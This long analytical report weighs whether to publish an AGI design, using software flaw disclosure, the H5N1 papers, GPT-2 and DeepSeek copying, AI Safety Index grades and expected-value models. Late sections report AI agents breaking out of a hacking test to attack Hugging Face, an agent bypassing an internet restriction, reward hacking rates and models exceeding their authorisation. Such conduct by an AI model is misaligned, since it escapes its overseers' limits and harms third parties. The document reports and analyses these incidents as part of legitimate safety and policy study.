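A security flaw in a program lets an intruder do something the program's makers never intended. The makers can usually repair the flaw with a *patch*, a small change to the code that users then install. People who find flaws commonly warn the makers privately, allow some time for a patch, and then publish the flaw.

Publication helps attackers in the short run. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras of the security company Symantec studied 18 *zero-day* attacks, which exploit a flaw before anyone has disclosed it (reported in The Register, 2012). A typical attack lasted 312 days. After disclosure, the number of attacks using the flaws rose by up to 100,000 times.

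Security researchers widely support publishing the details of software flaws, because one careful user of the information can protect everybody else. The software's maker writes a single patch, and it closes the flaw on every computer that installs it. This is almost the reverse of a weakest-link outcome. The result can be good even if only a tiny share of the people who use the details are careful, so the practice would look terrible if we judged it only by counting users.

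The benefit also depends on whether attackers would have found the flaw without help. Until recently, nobody had much data on this. *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017) reports that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had to get rare access to a private collection of flaws to study how long they stay hidden and how often other people find them. The chance of independent rediscovery was hard to estimate even for software, which has thousands of flaws and decades of records. A person with an unpublished AGI design has to guess that chance without any past cases.

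AI may be changing the balance in software too. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) lists three conditions for private warning followed by publication to work:

- Attackers don't already know about the flaw.
- The maker can patch it before somebody else finds it.
- Working out an attack from the patch takes longer than updating most users' computers.

AI agents put pressure on all three, since many people can use them to find the same flaw cheaply. The paper therefore proposes giving defenders early access to a new AI model, so that they can search for flaws with a better tool than attackers have. They would not have this advantage if the model were released to everyone at once or to no one.

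In Project Glasswing, a group of firms used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws while attackers had no access to it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) explains why such a project could help either attackers or defenders. Many users install patches slowly, so every published flaw gives attackers an opportunity. But the model can also find flaws that no attacker knew about, and repairing them prevents attackers from using them. Attackers did exploit some flaws in these firms' products, and they were already using more than half of those by the day of publication, so secrecy would not have kept that group of flaws from them.

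The defenders' advantage also varies with the software. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models in five software environments that had never been public. The models scored higher at repairing flaws than at attacking them in two environments, and lower in the other three. After a repair had stopped the original attack, another attack still succeeded in 92 of 524 tests, or about 18 percent, though the tests were not independent. Anyone who borrows the lesson that openness favours defenders therefore needs to know which software it came from.

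### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

H5N1 is a bird flu that rarely infects people but has killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual substitute for people in flu research. The researchers wanted to know which mutations to watch for in nature. Their papers could also help someone make a pandemic virus.

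The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. The board first recommended publishing the findings without the details that would let others repeat the work. In early 2012, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that might make the virus more contagious in mammals. The pause lasted more than eight months, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, a 2021 review.

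The board met again in March 2012 to consider revised papers and new information, some of it secret. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish Fouchier's after some revision. The majority thought that neither paper would directly help anyone misuse the research in the near term, because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The minority thought Fouchier's viruses seemed to be both. The voters had read the same paper and heard the same experts, but they disagreed about what the knowledge would allow someone to do, even before considering who might do it.

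They also disagreed about whether publication would help protect people from the virus. The majority expected the findings to improve monitoring of wild viruses and the choice of vaccines, and feared that withholding them would damage cooperation with countries where the virus was common. The minority replied that wild viruses might evolve differently from those in the studies, and that existing monitoring was too weak to catch a contagious strain before it spread. Akst reports in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't* that the government accepted the majority's advice in April.

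Public health workers did use the results. *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?* (Adam, Magee and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2013 outbreak in Cambodia that infected 26 people and killed 14. Investigators found that many patients carried viruses with some of the mutations from the laboratory strain, and the World Health Organization arranged work on a possible vaccine. The quick response may have brought that vaccine at least a month closer, but a vaccine takes three to six months to produce, too long to affect the peak of the outbreak. Investigators later found that the virus hadn't spread between people, and that the mutations had arisen after the patients were infected.

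Other researchers put the same mutations into a newer strain, but the mutations didn't make it spread between ferrets. Adam and colleagues conclude that the promised benefits had not appeared and the risks remained. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis from 2016, adds that health authorities can do little to contain a pandemic flu once it has emerged, however early they spot it.

There is no public record of an attack based on the papers. This might be because everyone capable of using them had no wish to, because those who wanted to attack lacked the ability, or because the papers were less useful than the minority feared. Only the first explanation would be encouraging about an AGI design, since plenty of capable groups want to build an AGI. The lack of a recorded attack is also weak evidence about an event that might happen once in a century. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*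 (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes the arguments for and against publishing as largely unresolved.

### When published knowledge helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe try to explain why openness seems to work in some fields and not in others. They ask how much a publication helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

How much a publication helps attackers depends on *counterfactual possession*, which is whether they would have got the knowledge anyway by discovering it or learning it from one another. It also depends on whether they can understand and apply what they read. A paper may contain everything they need, or be useless without expensive equipment and other expertise. Attackers can sometimes learn from defensive work too, for example by studying a detection system to find out how to avoid it.

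The same factors matter for defenders, as do how many people will look for a solution, whether one exists, and how hard it is to implement. Software does well on nearly all of these. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret helps less.

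Locks do much worse. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key to one of its doors. He acknowledged that the only simple and complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing the locks building by building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, although he had followed normal practice in his own field.

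Shevlane and Dafoe found that AI researchers borrowed disclosure customs from software security in 2019, when OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, a language model that could write passable fake news. OpenAI called its plan an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Critics who wanted a faster release drew on the same field, arguing that defenders needed the model in order to prepare and that software researchers often delayed publication for only about a month.

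The comparison with software security is imperfect because misuse of AI often exploits the way people live instead of an error in a program. Criminals once used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise one another by voice, which can't be patched. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but using it could mean monitoring private calls and flagging genuine calls as fake. Attackers can also train their systems to escape detection. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore tentatively conclude that publication will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases in AI, and more often than in software security. They don't weigh the other benefits of open science, which could still justify publishing.

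A defender such as Facebook employs many AI researchers, so it may be more likely than its attackers to discover a new technique first. If it does, publishing the technique would help the attackers most. Powerful states with their own researchers might learn little from it, but it could still help many weaker groups.

Their main argument concerns people who intend harm, but in an appendix they suggest extending it to people who use a technology negligently or put other goals ahead of safety. This second group comes close to this report's careless developers. For such people, the best protection is to repair the technology itself, and a researcher could delay publication until someone has done so. For an AGI design, this would mean publishing only after solving the control problem. If the solution came later, everyone replicating the design would have to adopt it, and careless developers would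 be the least likely to do so. A software company can install a patch on millions of computers automatically, but nobody can install a fix in a rival's secret AGI project.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Groups influence each other's decisions. In 1939, the French published partly because they expected others to, and the Columbia group then published because the French had. However, a lone discoverer who asks only what the whole field should do may keep secret a design that a careless rival is about to find. The advice is more useful when several groups could hold back together than when one person has no way to influence the others.

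### Choosing the analogy

A *reference class* is the set of past cases whose frequency someone uses to estimate a new one. The reference-class problem is that any event belongs to many such sets, which can have very different frequencies. An insurer handles this by narrowing the set from all drivers to those of the same age with the same kind of car, keeping the cases as similar as possible while leaving enough of them to be useful. For a published AGI design, the narrowest set is empty. Any wider set includes cases that differ in ways that may be decisive, and there are no results from a published AGI design to show which differences matter.

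The H5N1 dispute was partly about which comparison to use, since each supported a different conclusion about publishing. When the board's members explained their first recommendation, they compared their situation with that of nuclear physicists in the 1940s. The virologist Vincent Racaniello rejected the comparison. Zimmer, in *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill*, quotes him as saying that the plans for a nuclear weapon might enable a terrorist to make one, whereas Fouchier's finding enabled nothing "except more experiments". He saw the paper as ordinary science, which other people must be able to repeat.

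Choosing a field doesn't solve the problem, because cases within one field can also support different conclusions. Lewis and colleagues describe two others from biology. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that adding a single gene to mousepox let the virus kill vaccinated mice. Some experts thought the paper showed how to make a vaccine-resistant smallpox, while others credited it with prompting work on drugs against smallpox. In 2013 the discoverers of what seemed to be a new botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence because, they said, no existing antitoxin worked against it. Without the sequence, few groups could work on an antitoxin. When other laboratories finally received the bacteria, their tests contradicted the discoverers' claim. The mousepox case can support either publication or secrecy, and the toxin case suggests that secrecy may conceal mistakes as well as dangerous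 information.

The same difficulty affects less formal arguments. Goertzel and Pitt noted that terrorists make little use of published technology, but the rate to expect for an AGI design depends on whether it more closely resembles nuclear engineering or software that anyone can download.

An estimate can depend heavily on which past case AGI is thought to resemble. Suppose a person would use Beta(1, 9) for the careful share if AGI resembles fission and Beta(9, 1) if it resembles software. (Neither case supports such precise figures.) The chance that twenty replicators are all careful is practically zero on the first comparison and 31 percent on the second. If the person gives the comparisons equal weight, the expected careful share is 50 percent and the chance that all twenty are careful is 16 percent. If the person lowers the weight on software to one quarter, without any new evidence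 about AGI, these fall to 30 percent and 8 percent.

Breaking the analogies into parts, as Shevlane and Dafoe do, is better than choosing a single case as the analogy. An AGI design might resemble fission in how hard it is to defend against, software in how easily it spreads, and H5N1 in how much experts disagree about what it enables. Someone could then look for evidence on each part separately. But they would still have to decide how much each part matters, and they couldn't work that out from the three cases.

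This person would learn far more from a single real case than the firm optimist or pessimist would. If the first replicator was careful, that result would favour the software comparison by nine to one, and the expected careful share would rise from 50 to 84 percent. If the first replicator was careless, the expected share would fall to 16 percent. But whoever is considering the first disclosure has to decide before that case exists.

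## What copying of AI systems has shown so far

Developers have copied one another's AI systems since at least 2019. The copiers knew something about a method and had to decide how carefully to use it, so they resemble the readers of an AGI design more closely than nuclear physicists or flu researchers do. The important facts about each copy are who made it, how long it took and how much safety work its makers did.

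### GPT-2 and the students who copied it

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights. It released the other three in May, August and November, the largest with 1.5 billion weights. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), most of whom worked at OpenAI, explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that this gave OpenAI time to look for misuse of one version before releasing the next. OpenAI had described its method in a paper but left out the training code and some of the settings, so outsiders had something like an incomplete design.

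In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, reported that he had trained a copy of the full version of GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019), he estimated that this took about 200 hours of his time and 600 to 800 euros. Google gave him free computing power through a research programme, without a formal application, and for about a week he had a more powerful machine than OpenAI had used. He had never worked with the chips or this kind of model before. He said he would publish the weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

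On 6 June, Leahy set out his case for publishing, and on 13 June he withdrew it. A safety researcher from outside OpenAI had changed his mind, after an hour's conversation with the company's own researchers failed to. The researcher's argument was almost entirely about future systems rather than GPT-2. Someone would eventually build a system that really was dangerous, the researcher argued, and by then developers needed to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns.

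He also knew by then that his copy was poor. Leahy's *Addendum* gives its results on three tests of how badly a model predicts text, where lower is better. GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, and the copy scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. Leahy thought it wrote worse than the smallest version, which anyone could already download. At first this made him more inclined to publish, since the model seemed harmless, and he later called his decision to withhold it mostly symbolic. (He did think that somebody could have used it as a shortcut to a better copy.)

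Two master's students at Brown University published a working copy that August. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report results close to GPT-2's on most tests. Neither student had worked on language models before, and they adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from another group. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at commercial prices, but Google again provided it free. The students argued that withholding the weights would achieve little because so many people could do the same, and that defenders needed large language models to detect machine-written text.

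The students tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers with technical questions and got no answer, whereas OpenAI had contacted Leahy almost as soon as he announced his plan. A conversation might have changed their minds too. But they had a better argument for publishing than he did, because OpenAI had by then released the second-largest version of GPT-2.

Of the two known student copiers, one kept the copy private, but it barely worked, and the other released a working copy to the public. Counting one of the two as careful therefore overstates what caution achieved. The count also leaves out anyone who kept their copying quiet. Solaiman and colleagues say they were "largely unable to retrieve statuses of replication efforts" at other laboratories, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

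Some organisations with comparable models held back. Grover's developers released it in stages, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, kept some of its own private. These groups had no obligation to be cautious and no more reason to be than others, but they had reputations to protect and lost little by waiting.

By November OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse, and it acknowledged that motivated people could copy a language model even if its developer didn't release it. OpenAI could risk learning this way because a bad outcome would have meant spam and fake news, which people could notice and respond to.

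A staged release doesn't always last as long as planned. In 2022 the company Stability AI first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on hosted computers. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days later.

Restraint among copiers could only have delayed the spread of copies. Willison quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. In January 2026 Karpathy trained a slightly better model in three hours for about $73. The cost had fallen by a factor of roughly 2.5 every year, and at $73 almost anyone who can program could make a copy.

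### DeepSeek's R1

OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024, but kept its weights and training method private. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had comparable abilities and open weights. That took four months, compared with 23 for the first successful copy of GPT-3. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), OpenAI and Anthropic then moved ahead again with new closed models, and within months DeepSeek had updated R1 and nearly caught up.

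DeepSeek managed this without a disclosed design. It knew a model of this kind was possible and had skilled staff and many chips. It may also have used its rivals' models. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused it of training R1 and another model, V3, on answers collected from American systems since late 2024. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out what the data would have cost.

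The agencies' list of the models DeepSeek used includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after the original R1 came out. GPT-5's answers could have helped only with later versions, so the list doesn't show how much of the original R1 was DeepSeek's own work.

The evidence on R1's safety is mostly unfavourable. Özcan and colleagues report that testers kept finding new ways round its safeguards, and that the same was happening with the most recent models generally. But DeepSeek can't repair the copies of R1 that other people have already downloaded.

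Research has found that people who copy an open model's finished weights and retrain them for a harmless purpose can accidentally weaken the model's safety training, and that standard tests often miss the change. A developer who runs these tests may therefore unknowingly release a model that is less safe than the original. If this happened with an AGI design, the developer would be careless by this report's definition only if it should have known that the tests were inadequate, and it isn't obvious how anyone would judge that.

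### Training on a rival's answers

DeepSeek allegedly used *distillation*, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but the practice becomes contentious when a company distills a competitor's model.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of sending more than 16 million requests to its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. US agencies later added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the accused companies, and they believe the Chinese government probably knew about this. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China rejects the accusations. It also mentions a claim that an American company, Thinking Machines, used the outputs of a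 Moonshot model to generate early training data.

Anthropic argues that models made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is sensible. A copier trains its model on the original's answers to its prompts. Requests for dangerous instructions would produce refusals, and a model trained on these may learn to refuse. But a copier that wants a good programming assistant will ask about programming and get hardly any refusals. The NSA, CISA and the FBI list nine kinds of ability that DeepSeek took, including legal work, creative writing and acting as an agent, and none of the nine concerns safety.

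A copier can do its own safety training, so what it didn't copy doesn't determine how its model behaves. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, has compared models directly, including on *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives a rate of 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1 percent for two Anthropic models. Open-weight models from Z.ai and Moonshot, both on the agencies' list, were among the worst.

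But so was one from Nvidia, which is not on the list. Two closed models also did badly, with rates of 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Yet Google's larger Gemini models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Whether a company copied its model explains at most a small part of these results, and a developer can be careful about one danger while neglecting another.

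A company whose model is being distilled can limit the copying. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that its newest methods reduce harvested data by around 90 to 99 percent. Copiers can still buy records of other people's conversations with the model. Someone who has published a design has no such controls, because readers who have the design need no further access.

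### Comparing safety grades with capability

If more capable developers also tended to be more careful, there would be some reason to hope that the first groups to build from a design would take care. The most systematic attempt to grade developers on safety is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts in AI and its governance graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a voluntary company survey. The experts included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing.

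The agencies' accusations give a crude ranking of the companies' capabilities for roughly the same period. A company normally distils a model better than its own, so the companies whose models others copied should rank above those that copied them. Benchmark scores would give a finer ranking, but one that changes with nearly every release.

| Developer | Position in the agencies' account | Overall safety score (out of 4.3) | Overall grade | Grade for existential safety |
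|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Copied | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | Copied | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Copied | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | Neither | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | Alleged copier | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba | Alleged copier | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | Copied | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | Alleged copier | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | Neither | 0.33 | F | F |

The four copied companies average 1.90 and the three alleged copiers 0.74. Without xAI, every copied company would outscore every copier.

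Seven companies appear in both the capability and safety rankings, and the rank correlation, which measures how closely the two orders agree, is 0.58. On capability, the four copied companies share places one to four, so each is given the average, 2.5. The three copiers share places five to seven, so each is given 6. On safety, the order is Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Z.ai, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek.

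That result looks encouraging but is uncertain, because with seven companies the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.9 (using Fisher's standard approximation, which is rough for so few cases and so many ties). At a correlation of 0.5, eight developers would give practically the same interval, and it would take sixteen to exclude zero. The index covers only nine. Shuffling the labels also shows how weak the evidence is. Of the 35 ways to label three of the seven companies as copiers, 4, or 11 percent, separate the groups at least this well.

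The result also depends on how the two missing companies are classified. The correlation rises to 0.69 if Meta is counted as a leader and Mistral as a follower, and falls to 0.26 if they are swapped.

Even a firm correlation would be hard to interpret, because all the copied companies are American and all the alleged copiers are Chinese. The Future of Life Institute thinks that the ratings of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai largely reflect China's regulations, and none of the three has published a safety framework, a document that commits a company to tests and limits. They might have scored the same if they had never copied anything. The American company xAI and the French company Mistral also failed, so failure isn't confined to one country. The index also leaves out Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun, half of the companies the agencies accuse.

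The grades measure more than care as this report defines it. Ten of the 37 indicators concern how much information a company shares, and only four concern existential safety, meaning its preparations to prevent a catastrophe that could end or permanently cripple humanity. A company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing would score badly. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also warns against treating the scores as certificates of how safely a particular model performs.

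The index also wasn't designed to set a grade at which a developer counts as careful. Three of the nine developers have a C or better overall, and six have a D- or better. None has a C or better for existential safety, the category closest to whether a developer would hold back a dangerous AGI. The share that counts as careful could therefore be anywhere from zero to two thirds, depending on the grade required.

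All nine companies have also built advanced models. The selection correlation compares groups that would build with groups that wouldn't, so a ranking of builders alone can't measure it. Such a ranking could only suggest whether careful builders are likely to be ahead of careless ones.

Original developers and copiers are different groups, so who would copy an AGI design depends partly on who disclosed it. People often picture its readers as the leading laboratories, with their safety teams and published policies. If one of those laboratories disclosed the design, it would not be a copier, and the copiers would include companies like the three with an average of 0.74. If an unknown researcher disclosed it, Anthropic and OpenAI would be copiers too, and the average for all nine companies, 1.27, might be a better starting point.

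### How developers' conduct changed in 2026

The index's grades can also go out of date quickly. It had graded eight of the nine companies in December 2025, and by July 2026 four of them had a lower grade, one had a higher grade and three were unchanged.

Anthropic's grade stayed at C+, but the company had weakened one of its main commitments. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it must have before it develops or releases more capable models. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

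Publishing an AGI design takes away the lead of whoever was ahead, so a company whose policy is to pause only while it has a lead would lose its reason to pause just as more groups could build an AGI.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped commitments to pause. These four have the highest scores in the index, and some of them cited what their competitors might do, so their decisions were far from independent. If a few careful developers each wait only as long as the others do, one defection could make several of them careless in the same year.

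OpenAI then became more cautious. In July, during a test of hacking ability, a large group of its AI agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face's systems. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September an agent in training bypassed a restriction on internet access, and the company said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or use of them that involved tools. Later that month Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

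These pauses cost money, which makes them better evidence of care than any promise. The index's experts had just lowered OpenAI's grade from C+ to C, and they did not count the pauses because they considered nothing after 3 June. But OpenAI paused after its systems had caused trouble, and it could do so because people noticed and the systems stopped. Nor did it stay off the market for long, since Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, calls the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest frontier model. He also reports that OpenAI had begun to admit some outside evaluators, and that Anthropic, which had dropped its pause pledge in February, had voluntarily taken steps towards the rules it wants legislators to adopt.

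Some of the caution AI developers showed in 2026 came from government intervention. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to limit early access to GPT-5.6 to trusted partners so that it could assess the model. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their hacking abilities. A developer that looks careful because of its government's caution might behave differently under another government, and a published design would reach developers in many countries.

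Leahy's later career is one example of how a person's approach can change. After withholding his copy of GPT-2, he helped to found EleutherAI, which tried to reproduce GPT-3 in the open, and then Conjecture, the company with the strict rules about secret projects. Anyone who had classed him as careful or careless in 2019 would have had to change that judgment at least once.

### What would have to carry over to an AGI design

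The past copies could be a guide to an AGI design only if similar people built from it. The companies in the index are plausible candidates if the design needs enormous computing power. If it ran on ordinary computers, the replicators would look more like the students of 2019, but there would be far more of them and they wouldn't need Google's permission. We can't infer much about either group from the other, because the students had little money at stake and could change their minds in a week, whereas a company that has spent billions of dollars on chips must consider shareholders, customers and rivals before it changes course.

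For this record to apply to AGI, copiers would also have to be as careful without an original to follow as they were with one. Every copier described here worked on a kind of system that somebody else was already running. OpenAI had studied GPT-2 for months before anyone copied it, and DeepSeek could see how people used and misused o1. If somebody published an AGI design before building from it, the first replicators would have to find its dangers themselves. A company with no published safety framework can get by when it is a few months behind one that has tested a similar model, but if it finished first, it would have no one else's testing to rely on.

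Methods that worked for weaker systems would also have to work for an AGI. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and watched for harm, and in 2026 it trained its models until something went wrong and then paused. A developer that did the same with an AGI might be unable to reverse the first failure, even though it had earned a reputation for care by using these methods with every earlier model.

Finally, the known copiers would have to be typical of the unknown ones. Leahy and the Brown students announced their work because they wanted others to see it, while companies accused of distillation had reasons to hide it. The agencies date the first campaigns to late 2024, Anthropic made its accusations in February 2026, and the agencies published theirs in September. If developers replicating an AGI design could stay hidden for even half that time, some might finish before anyone knew about them.

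## Deciding whether to publish when the careful share is unknown

Someone who has found a workable AGI design must publish it or keep it secret without knowing how many of its builders would be careful. Let *c* be the chance that disclosure ends well, *B* the gain if it does and *H* the loss if it ends badly. The expected value of publishing is *cB* − (1 − *c*)*H*, which is positive only if

*c* > *H*/(*B* + *H*)

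*c* has to be above 90 percent if the loss would be nine times as large as the gain, and above 99 percent if it would be 99 times as large.

The chance of a good ending, *c*, can be very different from the careful share. In the earlier example of twenty independent and equally matched builders, if the first to finish decides the outcome, each builder must be 90 percent likely to be careful for *c* to reach 90 percent. If a careful majority can contain the others, about 67 percent is enough. If one careless builder can cause a disaster, each must be 99.5 percent likely to be careful.

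### What secrecy costs

*B* and *H* measure how much better or worse publishing could turn out than keeping the design secret, so they depend on how dangerous secrecy is. Suppose the future is either good, with a value of 100, or a disaster, with a value of 0. If secrecy has a 10 percent chance of ending in disaster, it is worth 90. Publishing then gains 10 if it ends well and loses 90 if it ends badly, which makes *H* nine times *B*. Publishing therefore breaks even at a 90 percent chance of ending well, the same chance that secrecy has. If secrecy had a 40 percent chance of disaster, publishing would need only a 60 percent chance of ending well to break even.

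Secrecy may delay defenders longer than attackers. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) considers a laboratory that has a dangerous AI model and is deciding whether to release it. If the laboratory keeps it private, other groups may still steal it, copy it or develop something equivalent. Commey assumes that each group does so at a constant rate λ, so its probability of having a substitute after *t* years is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). The baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which imply average waits of about 13 and 17 months.

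| Group | Has a substitute after one year of secrecy | Would have the model only through release |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunists with no other source | 0% | 100% |

With these rates, secrecy holds back the defenders more than the attackers it is meant to stop. Commey warns that this doesn't make release the better choice, because release also helps the opportunists and nobody can reverse it. The rates are also assumptions. For an AGI design, the attackers might be well-funded careless companies, and the opportunists might be everyone else who could build from the design but would never have found it. If one careless group is enough to cause a disaster, the opportunists could matter most. Secrecy also provides more time for a design than for a finished model, because a thief would still have to build the system.

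In the AI Futures Project's essay on secret training, Daniel Kokotajlo argues against secrecy mainly because it could lead to mistakes and concentrate power. He guesses that companies typically announce a major new ability three to nine months after they first have it, and he expects them to hide AGI for longer. A few dozen people would have to work out whether the system was trustworthy, and an equally small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Some faults would lead the system to stop people from noticing and fixing them, and a single fault of that kind could be catastrophic. Even if the system worked as intended, those few people could use it to take over the government.

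Kokotajlo used to think openness would start a race that somebody would win by neglecting safety. He now believes that rivals would race about as hard anyway, and that China's government would find out what was happening even if the American public did not. He notes that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He predicts that a secret project would most likely end with a superhuman AI whose makers wrongly think it has the right goals. If that is more likely than not, the break-even chance for a more open approach is below 50 percent.

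But he doesn't recommend publishing everything. He wants the public to know what the latest systems can do, and outside scientists to study them and criticise the company's *safety case*, the document that explains why it thinks the systems are safe. At least ten thousand researchers would get monitored access to the systems, but the weights would stay private. He expects this to put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking for danger. A company could do this without disclosing its design.

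His argument also applies less to a lone researcher who tells nobody and builds nothing, because he or she has no running system with hidden faults and no power to abuse. The main risk is that somebody else rediscovers or steals the design.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's essay doubted that going public would spread power. The commenter argued that whoever chooses a superhuman AI's goals has the power, and by default that means its developers. If they told the President, the power would pass to the President. If they tried to set up a public vote, the government would take over the process or the vote would work badly, because nobody has a reliable way to combine everyone's wishes. This is a serious objection to relying on openness to prevent a seizure of power, but it doesn't affect Kokotajlo's other point, that more people looking for faults would find more of them.

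Secrecy also delays whatever good an AGI could do. Bostrom points out that a superintelligent AI might prevent other disasters, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. He adds that almost 1 percent of the world's people die each year, so a short delay matters a lot to someone who cares mainly about people now alive and expects AI to extend their lives. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations should care mostly about avoiding extinction. Two people could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about *B* and *H*. Bostrom gave speed little weight because he expected slightly more openness to speed up AI only modestly, but publishing a complete design could bring AGI forward by years.

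### Waiting before deciding

A person who keeps a design secret can still publish it later, but publishing can't be undone, so they have a reason to wait even when publishing looks worthwhile. Suppose *B* is 1, *H* is 9, and *c* is equally likely to be 0.98 or 0.85. Publishing is worth 0.80 in the first case and −0.50 in the second, for an average of 0.15. If they find out which case is true before deciding, they can publish only in the first, which is worth half of 0.80, or 0.40, on average. Waiting is therefore better if the loss from waiting is less than 0.25, a quarter of the gain from a successful disclosure.

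Economists reason in the same way about factories and other investments that a firm can't undo. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how companies adopt AI, explains that a firm should usually want more than a positive expected return before it commits to an uncertain, irreversible investment. But delay is valuable only if the firm can still invest later, its possible losses are limited, and it faces a real decision at the end. Someone who keeps a design secret with no plan for learning more and no date for reconsidering has, in effect, decided never to publish.

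The 0.40 also assumes that waiting reveals *c* perfectly. Suppose instead that an investigation reports the correct value 80 percent of the time. Publishing only after a favourable report is then worth 0.27, still better than 0.15. If the report is right only 60 percent of the time, this falls to 0.14. Ignoring the report would then be slightly better, because publishing would have a small positive expected value even after an unfavourable one. An investigation has to be right at least 62 percent of the time to be useful in this decision.

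The finder of an AGI design can estimate how much computing power it needs, and so roughly how many groups could afford to build from it. They might learn from a small version how much extra work it takes to keep the system under control, although a full-sized AGI might behave differently. They can also watch whether likely builders give up profits for safety, and whether governments start to inspect large data centres. But they can't observe how a company would behave if it and all its rivals had a complete design, which is probably what they most need to know.

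Other people could at least check the finder's reasoning, but such checks seem to be rare in alignment research. In a pilot study of ten papers, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. Navaie was the only coder, and with such a small sample the true rate could be as high as 28 percent.

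Besides revealing *c*, waiting might raise it if researchers learn more about controlling AGI in the meantime. In the example, each percentage point added to *c* raises the average value of publishing by 0.1, so two points would more than double it, from 0.15 to 0.35.

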